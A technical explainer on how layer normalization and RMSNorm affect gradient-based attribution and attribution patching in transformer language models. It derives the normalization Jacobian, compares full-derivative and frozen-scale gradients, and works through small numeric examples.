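# Differentiating through layer normalization in gradient-based attribution

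## Background: normalization layers, the residual stream and gradient attribution

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a particular output. They multiply a change in the part's activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as those numbers change. Researchers apply these methods to transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, to find the few parts that drive a behaviour without switching off thousands of them one at a time.

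The gradient from the output to an early part of the model passes through normalization layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size before the next computation uses it. Each normalization layer divides its input by a number computed from that same input. An attribution method can either include the input's effect on this divisor when differentiating or treat the divisor as a constant. This choice changes the attribution scores without changing the model.

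### The residual stream

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. An embedding turns each token into a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small neural network that works on each position separately. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.

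Each block adds its output to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An attention block's output is usually described as the stacked results of all heads multiplied by one output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one slice per head and obtained the same vector as a sum of separate head outputs. MLP outputs can be split in the same way, and *Weight Patching* (2026) writes each neuron's output as its own addition to the stream. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this additive picture is central to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes, because it lets a researcher break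 the computation into contributions from individual components. A component is any part whose output an analyst wants to score: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a learned feature (a direction in activation space that an auxiliary model has picked out).

Normalization enters at the point where a block reads from the stream. If $x$ is the residual stream at one position before a layer, the layer computes

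$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x')),$$

where the attention block also reads the normalized vectors at other positions. After the last layer, one more normalization comes before the unembedding. Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm. The original transformer was post-norm: it normalized the stream itself after each addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed why the order matters for training. In a post-norm model the gradients near the output are large at the start, so training needs a warm-up period with a very small learning rate, and a pre-norm model can do without one. Most modern architectures are pre-norm, GPT-2 and LLaMA among them, according to *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025).

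Pre-norm simplifies attribution in that the residual stream is a plain sum from the embedding to the final normalization, with no rescaling along the way. But each attention and MLP block takes a normalized copy of the stream as input, which complicates attribution. A model with $L$ layers therefore has $2L+1$ normalization steps, or 25 for the 12-layer GPT-2 small.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two normalization layers cover nearly all of these models. The older is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed as a way to speed up training. In its usual form today it is

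$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector at one token position and $d$ is its number of entries, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The layer first subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, which is the normalization scale. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Some texts add it to $\sigma$ instead of under the root, an option that *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) mentions, but the difference is negligible here. Finally, the layer multiplies each entry by the corresponding learned gain in $\gamma$ and adds the corresponding learned bias in $\beta$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry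 multiplication.

Each token position has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, shared by all $d$ entries. The earlier batch normalization takes its statistics from many training examples instead. After training, batch normalization can use fixed statistics and becomes a linear step, but LayerNorm still computes a new $\sigma$ for every token.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that only the rescaling did useful work and that subtracting the mean was dispensable. Their RMSNorm drops the mean:

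$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

RMSNorm's scale is the root mean square of the entries. When the entries of $x$ average zero, RMSNorm and LayerNorm produce the same normalized vector. In one set of experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Of the two models in *Beyond Importance* (2026), GPT-2 small uses LayerNorm and Qwen2.5-1.5B uses RMSNorm. The scale plays the same role in both layers, so $\sigma$ can stand for either one.

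Much of the later mathematics relies on a property that both layers share. Doubling the whole input also doubles $\sigma$, so the output stays the same, apart from the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$. The output therefore depends on the direction of the residual stream but not on its length.

### Why the scale couples the components

Most of a normalization layer is compatible with an additive analysis. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that one can fold the mean subtraction, gain and bias into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division by $\sigma$ has to stay, and it makes the layer nonlinear, so normalizing the sum of two vectors does not give the sum of the two normalized vectors.

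The difficulty is easy to miss, because on any single input the sum still looks intact. Write the final residual stream as a sum of component outputs $c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$. With RMSNorm and an unembedding matrix $W_U$, the logits are

$$W_U\!\left(\gamma \odot \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_n}{\sigma}\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_U\!\left(\gamma \odot \frac{c_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) splits the logits in this way, with $\gamma$ and $1/\sigma$ combined into one scaling factor. The equation is exact, but each term depends on every component through $\sigma$, which is computed from all of the $c_i$ together, so removing one changes the divisor of every other term. Elhage and colleagues left layer normalization out of their analysis, reasoning that it merges into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling", and this dependence is what makes the scaling variable.

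A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let one component write $a = (1, 0)$ and another write $b = (0, 7)$, and let RMSNorm act on the sum with gain 1 and no $\varepsilon$. The stream is $(1, 7)$, the scale is 5, and the output is $(0.2, 1.4)$. Removing $b$ lowers the scale to about 0.71 and changes the output to $(1.41, 0)$. The first entry grows sevenfold, although $b$ never wrote anything to it. Removing $a$ instead lowers the scale only from 5 to 4.95, and the second entry rises from 1.40 to 1.41. A component therefore strongly affects the other components' contributions to the output if it makes up most of the stream, but hardly affects them if it is small.

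In a full model this happens at every normalization step. Baroni and colleagues observe that each component affects almost every later component through the scale. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues more broadly that additive updates do not make the stream linear in any useful sense. Adding a vector at one layer also changes the outputs of all later blocks, partly because of the normalization and partly because of the nonlinear functions inside the MLPs.

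### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching directly measures what a component does. It replaces the component's activation with the value it took on another input, reruns the model and records the change in output. A standard test case, the indirect object task, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should be completed with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the later "John" for "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The usual measure of output, or metric, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If patching a single head's activation from one run into the other changes this difference a lot, the head carries information about which name to produce. *Beyond Importance* notes that, because blocks add to the residual stream, replacing one component's vector leaves the rest of the sum at that point unchanged. The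 replacement affects only the blocks downstream.

In symbols, let $m$ be the metric as a function of one component's activation, with the prompt fixed. Let $a$ be the activation on that prompt and $a'$ the replacement. Activation patching measures

$$\Delta = m(a') - m(a).$$

The same formula applies to ablation, which aims to remove the component's contribution by setting $a'$ to zero, to the component's average over many inputs, or to its value on a counterfactual prompt.

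Testing every component takes a lot of compute because each one needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP\** that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. That count is for one pair of prompts, and a serious study averages over many.

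Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces the reruns with an estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m,$$

the activation difference multiplied by the gradient of the metric, with the gradient taken at $a$. This is the first-order Taylor approximation of $\Delta$: it measures the slope of the metric at the starting point and assumes that the slope holds all the way to $a'$. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the two activations for every component, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. So two forward passes and one backward pass score the whole model, where activation patching needs a forward pass per component. For all heads at all positions of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda puts the saving at roughly 30,000-fold.

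Linearity also means that the score of an attention block is the sum of its heads' scores, since the heads operate in parallel within one layer. Scores do not necessarily add up across layers, where a later component's activation depends on an earlier one's.

Nanda presents the method as a tool for exploration, and Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter, ranking components by estimated effect and then checking the top of the list with real patches. The gap between $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta$ depends on how much the slope changes between $a$ and $a'$. Nanda lists five sources of this curvature in a transformer: the softmax in attention, the neurons' activation functions, the multiplication of attention weights by the values they carry, the normalization layers, and the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities. The choice of how to differentiate through normalization can correct only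 the errors that come from the normalization layers.

### Two gradients for one forward pass

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of partial derivatives of each output entry with respect to each input entry. The backward pass starts with the gradient of the metric at the output and multiplies it by each layer's transposed Jacobian in turn until it reaches the activations of interest. A normalization layer's Jacobian therefore affects the gradient of every component upstream.

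Automatic differentiation software, which carries out the backward pass, treats $\sigma$ as a function of $x$ and includes its derivative by default, giving the full derivative. This is useful in training. Zhang and Sennrich backpropagate through the root mean square and find that the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, which in effect adjusts the learning rate automatically. But analysts compute attributions to predict what happens when a component changes, and they have no particular reason to prefer the default for that purpose.

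The alternative, the frozen scale, applies a stop-gradient to $\sigma$ in the code of the normalization layer. A stop-gradient passes a value through unchanged in the forward pass and sets its derivative to zero in the backward pass. The layer is then differentiated as if $\sigma$ were a constant, which removes the scale term from its Jacobian but keeps the derivatives of mean subtraction and gain. Nanda describes an equivalent trick in TransformerLens, a library for inspecting transformers, where the user feeds previously stored scales back into the layer as constants. He considers this principled if the model does not use normalization to compute anything of substance and "pretty broken" if it does, but does not settle which is the case.

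The forward pass is the same with either gradient. The layer still divides by the $\sigma$ of the current input, so the logits are identical and a real ablation has the same effect. Only the estimate of that effect changes. Freezing the scale in this sense is a much milder change than the one Baroni and colleagues made to GPT-2. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average in the forward pass and had to fine-tune the model to recover its performance.

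In the earlier example, where $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 7)$, we can ablate $b$ by setting it to zero and compare the actual change in each output entry with the two estimates.

| Output entry | Real change | Estimate with full derivative | Estimate with frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.21 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Second | −1.40 | −0.03 | −1.40 |

On the second entry, where $b$ added its 7, the frozen-scale estimate is exactly right and the full-derivative estimate is close to zero. The component $b$ affects the first entry only through $\sigma$, so the frozen-scale estimate there is zero, while the full-derivative estimate has the right sign but only about a sixth of the true size. For the small component $a$, the two estimates are nearly the same, differing by less than 0.03 on either entry.

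## The derivative of a normalization layer and the direction it removes

The two estimates in the table above differ because of the scale term in the normalization layer's Jacobian. This term is a rank-one matrix, so it responds only to input changes along a single direction, that of the residual stream.

### Deriving the Jacobian

The chain rule gives the derivative of LayerNorm as the product of the derivatives of its steps. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) works through these steps in a study of how to train post-norm transformers. It omits the small constant $\varepsilon$, but keeping it takes little extra work and will be useful below.

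Mean subtraction is linear. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector of $d$ ones and define

$$P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad \bar x = Px = x - \mu\mathbf{1}.$$

The derivative of $\bar x$ with respect to $x$ is the matrix $P$. This matrix is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the mean is already zero after the first application.

The scale satisfies $\sigma^2 = \bar x^\top \bar x/d + \varepsilon$. Differentiating both sides gives $2\sigma\,\partial\sigma/\partial x = (2/d)\,\bar x^\top P$, and since $P\bar x = \bar x$,

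$$\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial x} = \frac{\bar x^\top}{d\sigma}.$$

So $\sigma$ grows fastest when the input moves along $\bar x$, and to first order it does not change when the input moves at right angles to $\bar x$.

The normalized vector is $\bar x/\sigma$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{\bar x}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{1}{\sigma}P - \frac{\bar x}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\bar x^\top}{d\sigma}.$$

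The first term comes from the numerator and the second from the denominator. The gain multiplies the result by $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, the matrix with the entries of $\gamma$ on its diagonal, and the bias drops out because it does not depend on $x$. Factoring out $P$ gives the full derivative:

$$J_{\text{full}} = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{\bar x\bar x^\top}{d\sigma^2}\right)P.$$

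With the frozen scale, the stop-gradient sets $\partial\sigma/\partial x$ to zero and the second term disappears:

$$J_{\text{frozen}} = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{1}{\sigma}P.$$

As Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, observe, holding the scale constant makes the layer a linear map: apart from gain and bias, it is the centring matrix times a number. Subtracting one Jacobian from the other leaves the scale term,

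$$J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{frozen}} = -\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{\bar x\bar x^\top}{d\sigma^3}.$$

For RMSNorm, the same formulas hold with $I$ in place of $P$ and $x$ in place of $\bar x$.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) also gives the Jacobian entry by entry. If $z = \bar x/\sigma$ is the normalized vector before the gain, then

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{I_{ij} - 1/d}{\sigma} - \frac{\bar x_i\bar x_j}{d\sigma^3},$$

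where $I_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The last fraction connects every input entry to every output entry, and the connection is strongest between entries that are already far from the mean. Pre-norm models tend to develop a few extremely large activations, which Trochelmann's group lists among the weaknesses of that design. Where these occur, the scale term mostly concerns the few entries that hold them.

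### A projection away from the residual stream

Let $\hat x = \bar x/\lVert\bar x\rVert$ be the unit vector along $\bar x$, and let $s = \lVert\bar x\rVert^2/d$ be the variance of the input's entries, so that $\sigma^2 = s + \varepsilon$. The bracket in the full derivative then becomes

$$I - \frac{\bar x\bar x^\top}{d\sigma^2} = I - a\,\hat x\hat x^\top, \qquad a = \frac{s}{s+\varepsilon},$$

a form that appears in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026). With $\varepsilon = 0$, the factor $a$ is exactly 1. Multiplying a vector $v$ by the bracket then gives $v - (\hat x\cdot v)\hat x$, which is $v$ without its component along $\hat x$. A second multiplication changes nothing, because that component is already gone. This is what it means for the matrix to be an orthogonal projection.

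*Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (Tomihari and Sato, 2025) writes the Jacobian as a product of two projections, one away from the all-ones vector and one away from the centred input $\bar x$. The entries of $\bar x$ sum to zero, so the two directions are orthogonal, and Trochelmann and colleagues use this to prove that the product is also a projection. It removes two directions and leaves the other $d-2$ unchanged. Freezing the scale removes only the all-ones direction and keeps $d-1$. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, the full derivative keeps 766 directions and the frozen-scale derivative keeps 767.

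Removing $\hat x$ is not negligible, even though it is only one direction in 768. The component outputs add up to the residual stream, so after centring, their projections onto $\hat x$ must add up to the stream's entire length, a constraint that doesn't apply to a typical direction in activation space.

Trochelmann and colleagues show that the full Jacobian can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of the largest absolute gain divided by $\sigma$, and they use this bound to explain why gradients vanish in post-norm models whose activations grow. The frozen Jacobian has the same bound because $P$ is also a projection, so freezing the scale does not make the gradient explode.

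With a positive $\varepsilon$, the layer shrinks the component along $\hat x$ to a fraction $1-a$ of its size. This fraction is tiny in practice. Trochelmann and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$, so at a variance of 1 about a millionth of the component remains. The exception is an input whose entries are so close to equal that its variance is far below $\varepsilon$. Then $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and barely depends on the input, so the full derivative is nearly the same as the derivative with the scale frozen.

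### The backward pass

Attribution uses the transposed Jacobian. Let $g$ be the gradient of the metric $m$ with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to its input is

$$\nabla_x m = J_{\text{full}}^\top g = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[P(\gamma\odot g) - a\,\big(\hat x\cdot(\gamma\odot g)\big)\,\hat x\Big].$$

The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the gain $\gamma$, subtracts its mean, subtracts its component along $\hat x$, and divides by $\sigma$. Freezing the scale skips only the subtraction along $\hat x$. Because the backward pass applies the gain before this subtraction, the gain cannot restore the removed component. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the outgoing gradient is orthogonal to $\bar x$ for any $\gamma$.

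*Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to get this result without computing the projection. The paper designs a transformer that simulates the training of a smaller transformer during its own forward pass, and the term along $\hat x$ was inefficient to build out of ordinary layers. The construction moves the layer's input a small step along the incoming gradient, applies the normalization again and divides the change in output by the step size. This works because the Jacobian without gain is symmetric, so multiplying by it gives the same result as multiplying by its transpose. The printed formula has a plus sign where the projection needs a minus, and it lacks a factor of $1/d$. The same method can test attribution code. Moving the input also changes $\sigma$, so the difference approximates the full derivative. If a backward pass differs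 from it along $\hat x$, the code probably treats $\sigma$ as a constant.

### Why the gradient has no component along the input

The layer's output does not depend on the length of its input, an invariance that Ba and colleagues noted for individual training cases. The slope of the metric along the input is therefore zero. Since a gradient's component in any direction is the slope in that direction, the gradient has no component along the input.

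Researchers knew this from batch normalization. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) applies the argument to weights that feed a normalization layer. Scaling these weights leaves the loss unchanged, so their gradient is orthogonal to them. *A theoretical framework for deep locally connected ReLU network* (2018) derives the projection for activations and concludes that any gradient sent back through batch normalization is orthogonal to the layer's input. In batch normalization, that input is a list of one neuron's values on many examples. LayerNorm instead normalizes the residual stream at one token, which is the sum of the components, so the orthogonality constrains the components' attribution scores.

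The two gradients also differ geometrically. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, state that LayerNorm's outputs all lie on an ellipsoid. With a gain of 1 and no bias, it is a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. The full derivative correctly predicts that a small change in the input moves the output along the surface. The frozen scale can predict a move straight towards the centre, where the layer never produces an output. This argument favours the full derivative only for small changes, because a large step along a tangent also leaves the sphere, and removing a whole component is often a large step.

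### Scores that sum to zero

Suppose that the metric is a logit read from the final normalization layer, so that $g$ is one row of the unembedding matrix. Write the input as a sum of vectors, $x = c_1 + \dots + c_n$, and give each one the score $c_i\cdot\nabla_x m$. This score estimates how much the logit would fall if $c_i$ were zero. (For a zero ablation the change in activation is $-c_i$, so the attribution patching estimate is the score with its sign reversed.)

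Since the gradient is the same for every $c_i$, the scores sum to $x\cdot\nabla_x m$, the input times the gradient. For the full derivative this depends on

$$J_{\text{full}}\,x = (1-a)\,\gamma\odot\frac{\bar x}{\sigma} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\;\gamma\odot\frac{\bar x}{\sigma},$$

which vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove this limit for LayerNorm without gain or bias. In their notation, where $y$ is the centred input and $s$ the scale, the value before taking the limit should be $y\varepsilon/s^3$. One line of the proof has $y\varepsilon/s$ instead, a slip that does not affect the conclusion. Ali and colleagues had earlier found the same factor, in the form $1 - \mathrm{Var}[x]/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$, as the ratio between the total score before the layer and the total after it.

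Let $m_0 = g\cdot(\gamma\odot\bar x)/\sigma$ be the logit before the bias term. The two totals are

$$\sum_i \text{score}_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\,m_0 \approx 0 \quad\text{(full derivative)}, \qquad \sum_i \text{score}_i = m_0 \quad\text{(frozen scale)}.$$

With the full derivative, the scores sum to zero whether the logit is 20 or −5, as long as the sum includes every vector in the stream, including the embedding. At the final normalization layer, this result applies to the entire input to the unembedding. At earlier layers of a pre-norm model, it applies only to the path through the layer, because the stream also continues past the layer unnormalized.

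Mehri and colleagues trace the cancellation to division in general. If input times gradient, plus the corresponding terms for biases, reproduces the value of both the numerator and the denominator, then the quotient rule gives the numerator a total score equal to the output and the denominator a total score of minus the output. LayerNorm's denominator meets this condition only when $\varepsilon = 0$, so they prove its case separately.

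The cancellation works out differently for each component. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the score under the full derivative is

$$\text{score}_i^{\text{full}} = \text{score}_i^{\text{frozen}} - p_i\,m_0, \qquad p_i = \frac{\bar x\cdot c_i}{\lVert\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the component's share of the stream's length. The shares sum to 1, although a component that points against the stream has a negative share. The frozen-scale score counts only what a component adds to the numerator. The full derivative also subtracts part of the output, in proportion to how much the component enlarges the denominator. A vector at right angles to the stream gets the same score with both methods.

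Mehri and colleagues consider the zero total a defect and the negative scores from the denominator counterproductive. They want the scores to sum to the output, a property called completeness, and freezing the scale restores it for this layer. But individual scores can still be wrong when their total is right.

### A worked example

An example with two components shows this. Let $c_1 = (3, 0)$ and $c_2 = (0, 4)$, and normalize their sum to unit length. Unit-length normalization differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor. The sum $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so the normalized vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The output is its first entry, 0.6.

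With the frozen scale, the gradient of the output is $(1, 0)/5 = (0.2, 0)$. Multiplying by the components gives scores of 0.6 for $c_1$ and 0 for $c_2$. For the full derivative, we first remove the part of $(1, 0)$ that lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$. That part is $0.6\times(0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$, and dividing by 5 gives the gradient $(0.128, -0.096)$. The scores are then $3\times 0.128 = 0.384$ for $c_1$ and $4\times(-0.096) = -0.384$ for $c_2$.

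To find each component's real effect, we remove it and normalize again. Without $c_1$, the vector is $(0, 4)$ and the output falls from 0.6 to 0, so the effect of $c_1$ was 0.6. Without $c_2$, the vector is $(3, 0)$ and the output rises from 0.6 to 1, so the effect of $c_2$ was −0.4.

| Component | Score, frozen scale | Score, full derivative | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1 = (3, 0)$ | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
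| $c_2 = (0, 4)$ | 0 | −0.384 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

Freezing the scale gives the exact effect of $c_1$ but misses the effect of $c_2$ completely. The full derivative is nearly right for $c_2$ but underestimates the effect of $c_1$ by more than a third. The negative score of $c_2$ comes entirely from the denominator, but it reflects a real effect, since removing $c_2$ raises the output. The real effects sum to 0.2, which matches neither method's total, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either method.

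To see where the errors come from, consider how a removal changes the numerator and denominator of the output separately. Let $N = g\cdot(\gamma\odot\bar x)$ be the numerator, so that $m_0 = N/\sigma$. Suppose that a component contributes $n$ to this numerator and that removing it changes the scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. The exact change in output is

$$\frac{N-n}{\sigma'} - \frac{N}{\sigma} = -\frac{n}{\sigma} + (N-n)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

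The first term on the right is the frozen-scale estimate. The second term, which that estimate omits, is the change from rescaling whatever remains after the removal. Removing $c_1$ leaves a numerator of zero, so the omitted term is also zero. When $c_2$ is removed, the numerator is still 3 and the scale falls from 5 to 3, which accounts for the whole increase of 0.4.

The full derivative includes the rescaling but applies it to the original numerator $N$, because a first-order estimate ignores the interaction between the two changes. For $c_1$, whose share of the length is 0.36, it predicts that the smaller scale will restore $0.36\times 0.6 = 0.216$ of the output, but removing $c_1$ leaves nothing in the numerator to rescale. For a sufficiently small change, the interaction is negligible and the full derivative is the accurate one, but neither gradient is reliable for every full removal.

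### How far apart the two estimates are

The scale term also gives the difference between the two estimates for any change $\delta$ in the layer's input. Multiplying the term by $g$ on one side and $\delta$ on the other, with $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{full}} - \hat\Delta_{\text{frozen}} = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(\hat x\cdot\delta)\,\big(\hat x\cdot(\gamma\odot g)\big).$$

Removing $c_2$ in the example means $\delta = (0, -4)$, so the right-hand side is $-\tfrac15\times(-3.2)\times 0.6 = 0.384$, which matches the table after reversing the sign. The formula is exact for one normalization layer and a given incoming gradient $g$. In a deep model, a component's gradient may pass through many normalization layers, and $g$ then depends on how the analyst treated the downstream ones.

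The factor $1/\sigma$ is large when the residual stream has a small norm. Kan and colleagues report that the stream can grow exponentially with depth in pre-norm models, which would make the difference smaller in later layers for a given $\delta$ and $g$. But $1/\sigma$ also multiplies the frozen-scale estimate, so it doesn't affect the relative size of the difference.

The factor $\hat x\cdot\delta$ is the change in the stream's length, to first order. It is largest when an ablation removes a component that makes up most of the stream. In the earlier example, with $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 7)$, removing $b$ makes both this factor and the difference between the estimates 49 times larger than removing $a$ does. A change in a random direction has little effect on the length, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Replacing an activation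 with its value on a similar prompt, rather than with zero, should also keep this factor small, because whatever the two activations have in common cancels in $\delta$.

The last factor, $\hat x\cdot(\gamma\odot g)$, does not depend on the component at all. It measures how strongly the metric would respond if the normalized vector became longer without changing direction. In an attention head, for example, longer inputs to the queries and keys generally make the attention pattern sharper. For a logit or a logit difference at the final normalization layer, the factor equals $m_0/\sqrt d$, and the formula simplifies to

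$$\hat\Delta_{\text{full}} - \hat\Delta_{\text{frozen}} = -\frac{\hat x\cdot\delta}{\lVert\bar x\rVert}\,m_0.$$

If a patch shortens the stream by 10% to first order, the full-derivative estimate exceeds the frozen-scale estimate by 10% of the current output. The gap between the estimates therefore depends on the metric as well as the patch. If the final logits for "Mary" and "John" are nearly equal, the two gradients give nearly the same direct effect on the logit difference for every component, even one that dominates the stream (leaving aside any bias term). They can disagree widely on the logit of "Mary" alone, which may be far from zero on the same prompt.

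## Attribution patching with the full derivative

Standard attribution patching takes its gradients from an ordinary backward pass, which includes the derivative of every normalization scale. The gap formula above covers one normalization layer, but GPT-2 small has 25. Their combined effect depends on the skip connections, which carry part of the gradient past the normalizations inside the blocks.

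### One backward pass through a pre-norm transformer

We number the attention and MLP blocks together from 0 to $K-1$, where $K = 24$ for GPT-2 small. At one token position, let $x_k$ be the residual stream before block $k$ and $b_k$ the block's output, so that $x_{k+1} = x_k + b_k$. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to $x_k$.

The backward pass starts at the logits and first reaches the final normalization, which removes the gradient's component along the last residual vector. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, this means that $x_K\cdot g_K = 0$. At each block, going backwards, the gradient is then the sum of two parts:

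$$g_k = g_{k+1} + J_k^\top h_k.$$

The first part, $g_{k+1}$, comes back unchanged along the skip path, and the second part comes back through the block. $h_k$ is the gradient at the output of the block's normalization, and $J_k$ is that normalization's Jacobian, which removes the component along $x_k$. In an attention block, $h_k$ also includes gradients from later positions that attended to this one, but they all pass through this position's normalization.

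Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derives the same structure for the forward direction. Each pre-norm block has a Jacobian of the form $I + A_k$, where $A_k$ is the Jacobian of the normalization and block together. Multiplying these over several blocks gives

$$\prod_k (I + A_k) = I + \sum_k A_k + (\text{products of two or more } A_k).$$

The identity term is the direct path from a component to the final normalization, and every other term is a path through at least one block and its normalization. A post-norm model has no identity term, because each layer normalizes the whole stream. Emadi also warns that the identity term does not guarantee a large gradient, since the other terms can cancel it.

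Because of the skip path, $g_k$ is generally not orthogonal to $x_k$ in the middle of the network. But the part that returns through the block is, so $x_k\cdot g_k = x_k\cdot g_{k+1}$. Substituting $x_k = x_{k+1} - b_k$ and working backwards from $x_K\cdot g_K = 0$ gives

$$x_k\cdot g_k = -\sum_{j=k}^{K-1} b_j\cdot g_{j+1}.$$

Each term in the sum is the score of one later block, which is its output times the gradient there. The full derivative therefore gives the stream at any depth a score equal to minus the total score of all later blocks. When $k = 0$, this means the scores of the embedding and all the blocks sum to zero at every token position. The zero total found earlier for the final normalization holds for the whole network for the same reason, because doubling the embedding and every block output would leave every normalized vector, and so the logits, unchanged.

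### Choosing which scales to freeze

An analyst can apply a stop-gradient to some normalization layers and not others. A pre-norm model has three kinds of places to apply one.

| Normalization | Number | What freezing its scale changes |
|---|---|---|
| Final, before the unembedding | 1 | The scores of all components |
| Before an attention block | $L$ | The scores of earlier components, through this block's queries, keys and values |
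| Before an MLP block | $L$ | The scores of earlier components, through this block's neurons |

The final normalization can affect every component's score because every path to the logits goes through it. It is the only normalization between the last MLP block and the logits, so freezing the others has no effect on that block's score. An early attention head's score can depend on how the analyst treats each of the many normalizations downstream of it.

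Some models also normalize the output of each block. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, does this with RMSNorm, so an attention block computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Norm}_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{in}}(x))\big).$$

Two extra normalizations per layer raise the total from $2L+1$ to $4L+1$. The skip path is still unaffected, but the gradient at the block's raw output, before the output normalization, is now orthogonal to that output. The full derivative therefore gives the raw output of a whole attention block a score of zero, even though zeroing it would remove everything the block adds to the stream. The heads' raw outputs add up to the block's, so their scores also sum to zero at each position.

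For a whole block, the analyst can avoid this by scoring the output after normalization. Individual heads are harder to score because their outputs are separate only before normalization. Freezing the output scale makes the head scores sum to the score of the normalized output, but it ignores the way normalization enlarges the other heads' outputs when one head is removed.

### Nanda's argument about LayerNorm

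In the original post on attribution patching, Nanda calls LayerNorm's rescaling a "particularly thorny non-linearity". He compares it to projecting a two-dimensional vector onto the unit circle and considers it almost linear. The exception is the direction of the stream itself, which the Jacobian removes, so the ordinary gradient predicts no change in the layer's output for a patch along it. In the gap formula, $\hat x\cdot\delta$ is largest for a given patch size when the patch is along the stream, and zero when the patch is at right angles to it.

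Nanda expects attribution patching to work well for small components because two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal unless something correlates them. Most of the residual stream is unrelated to the behaviour under study, so a patch to one head should be nearly orthogonal to the stream. A component is small if its output is small relative to the rest of the stream, and this can change with depth. An early block's output can be a large part of the stream at the next normalization and a much smaller part at the final one. The argument is weaker for zero ablation, because component outputs that add up to the stream cannot all be orthogonal to it.

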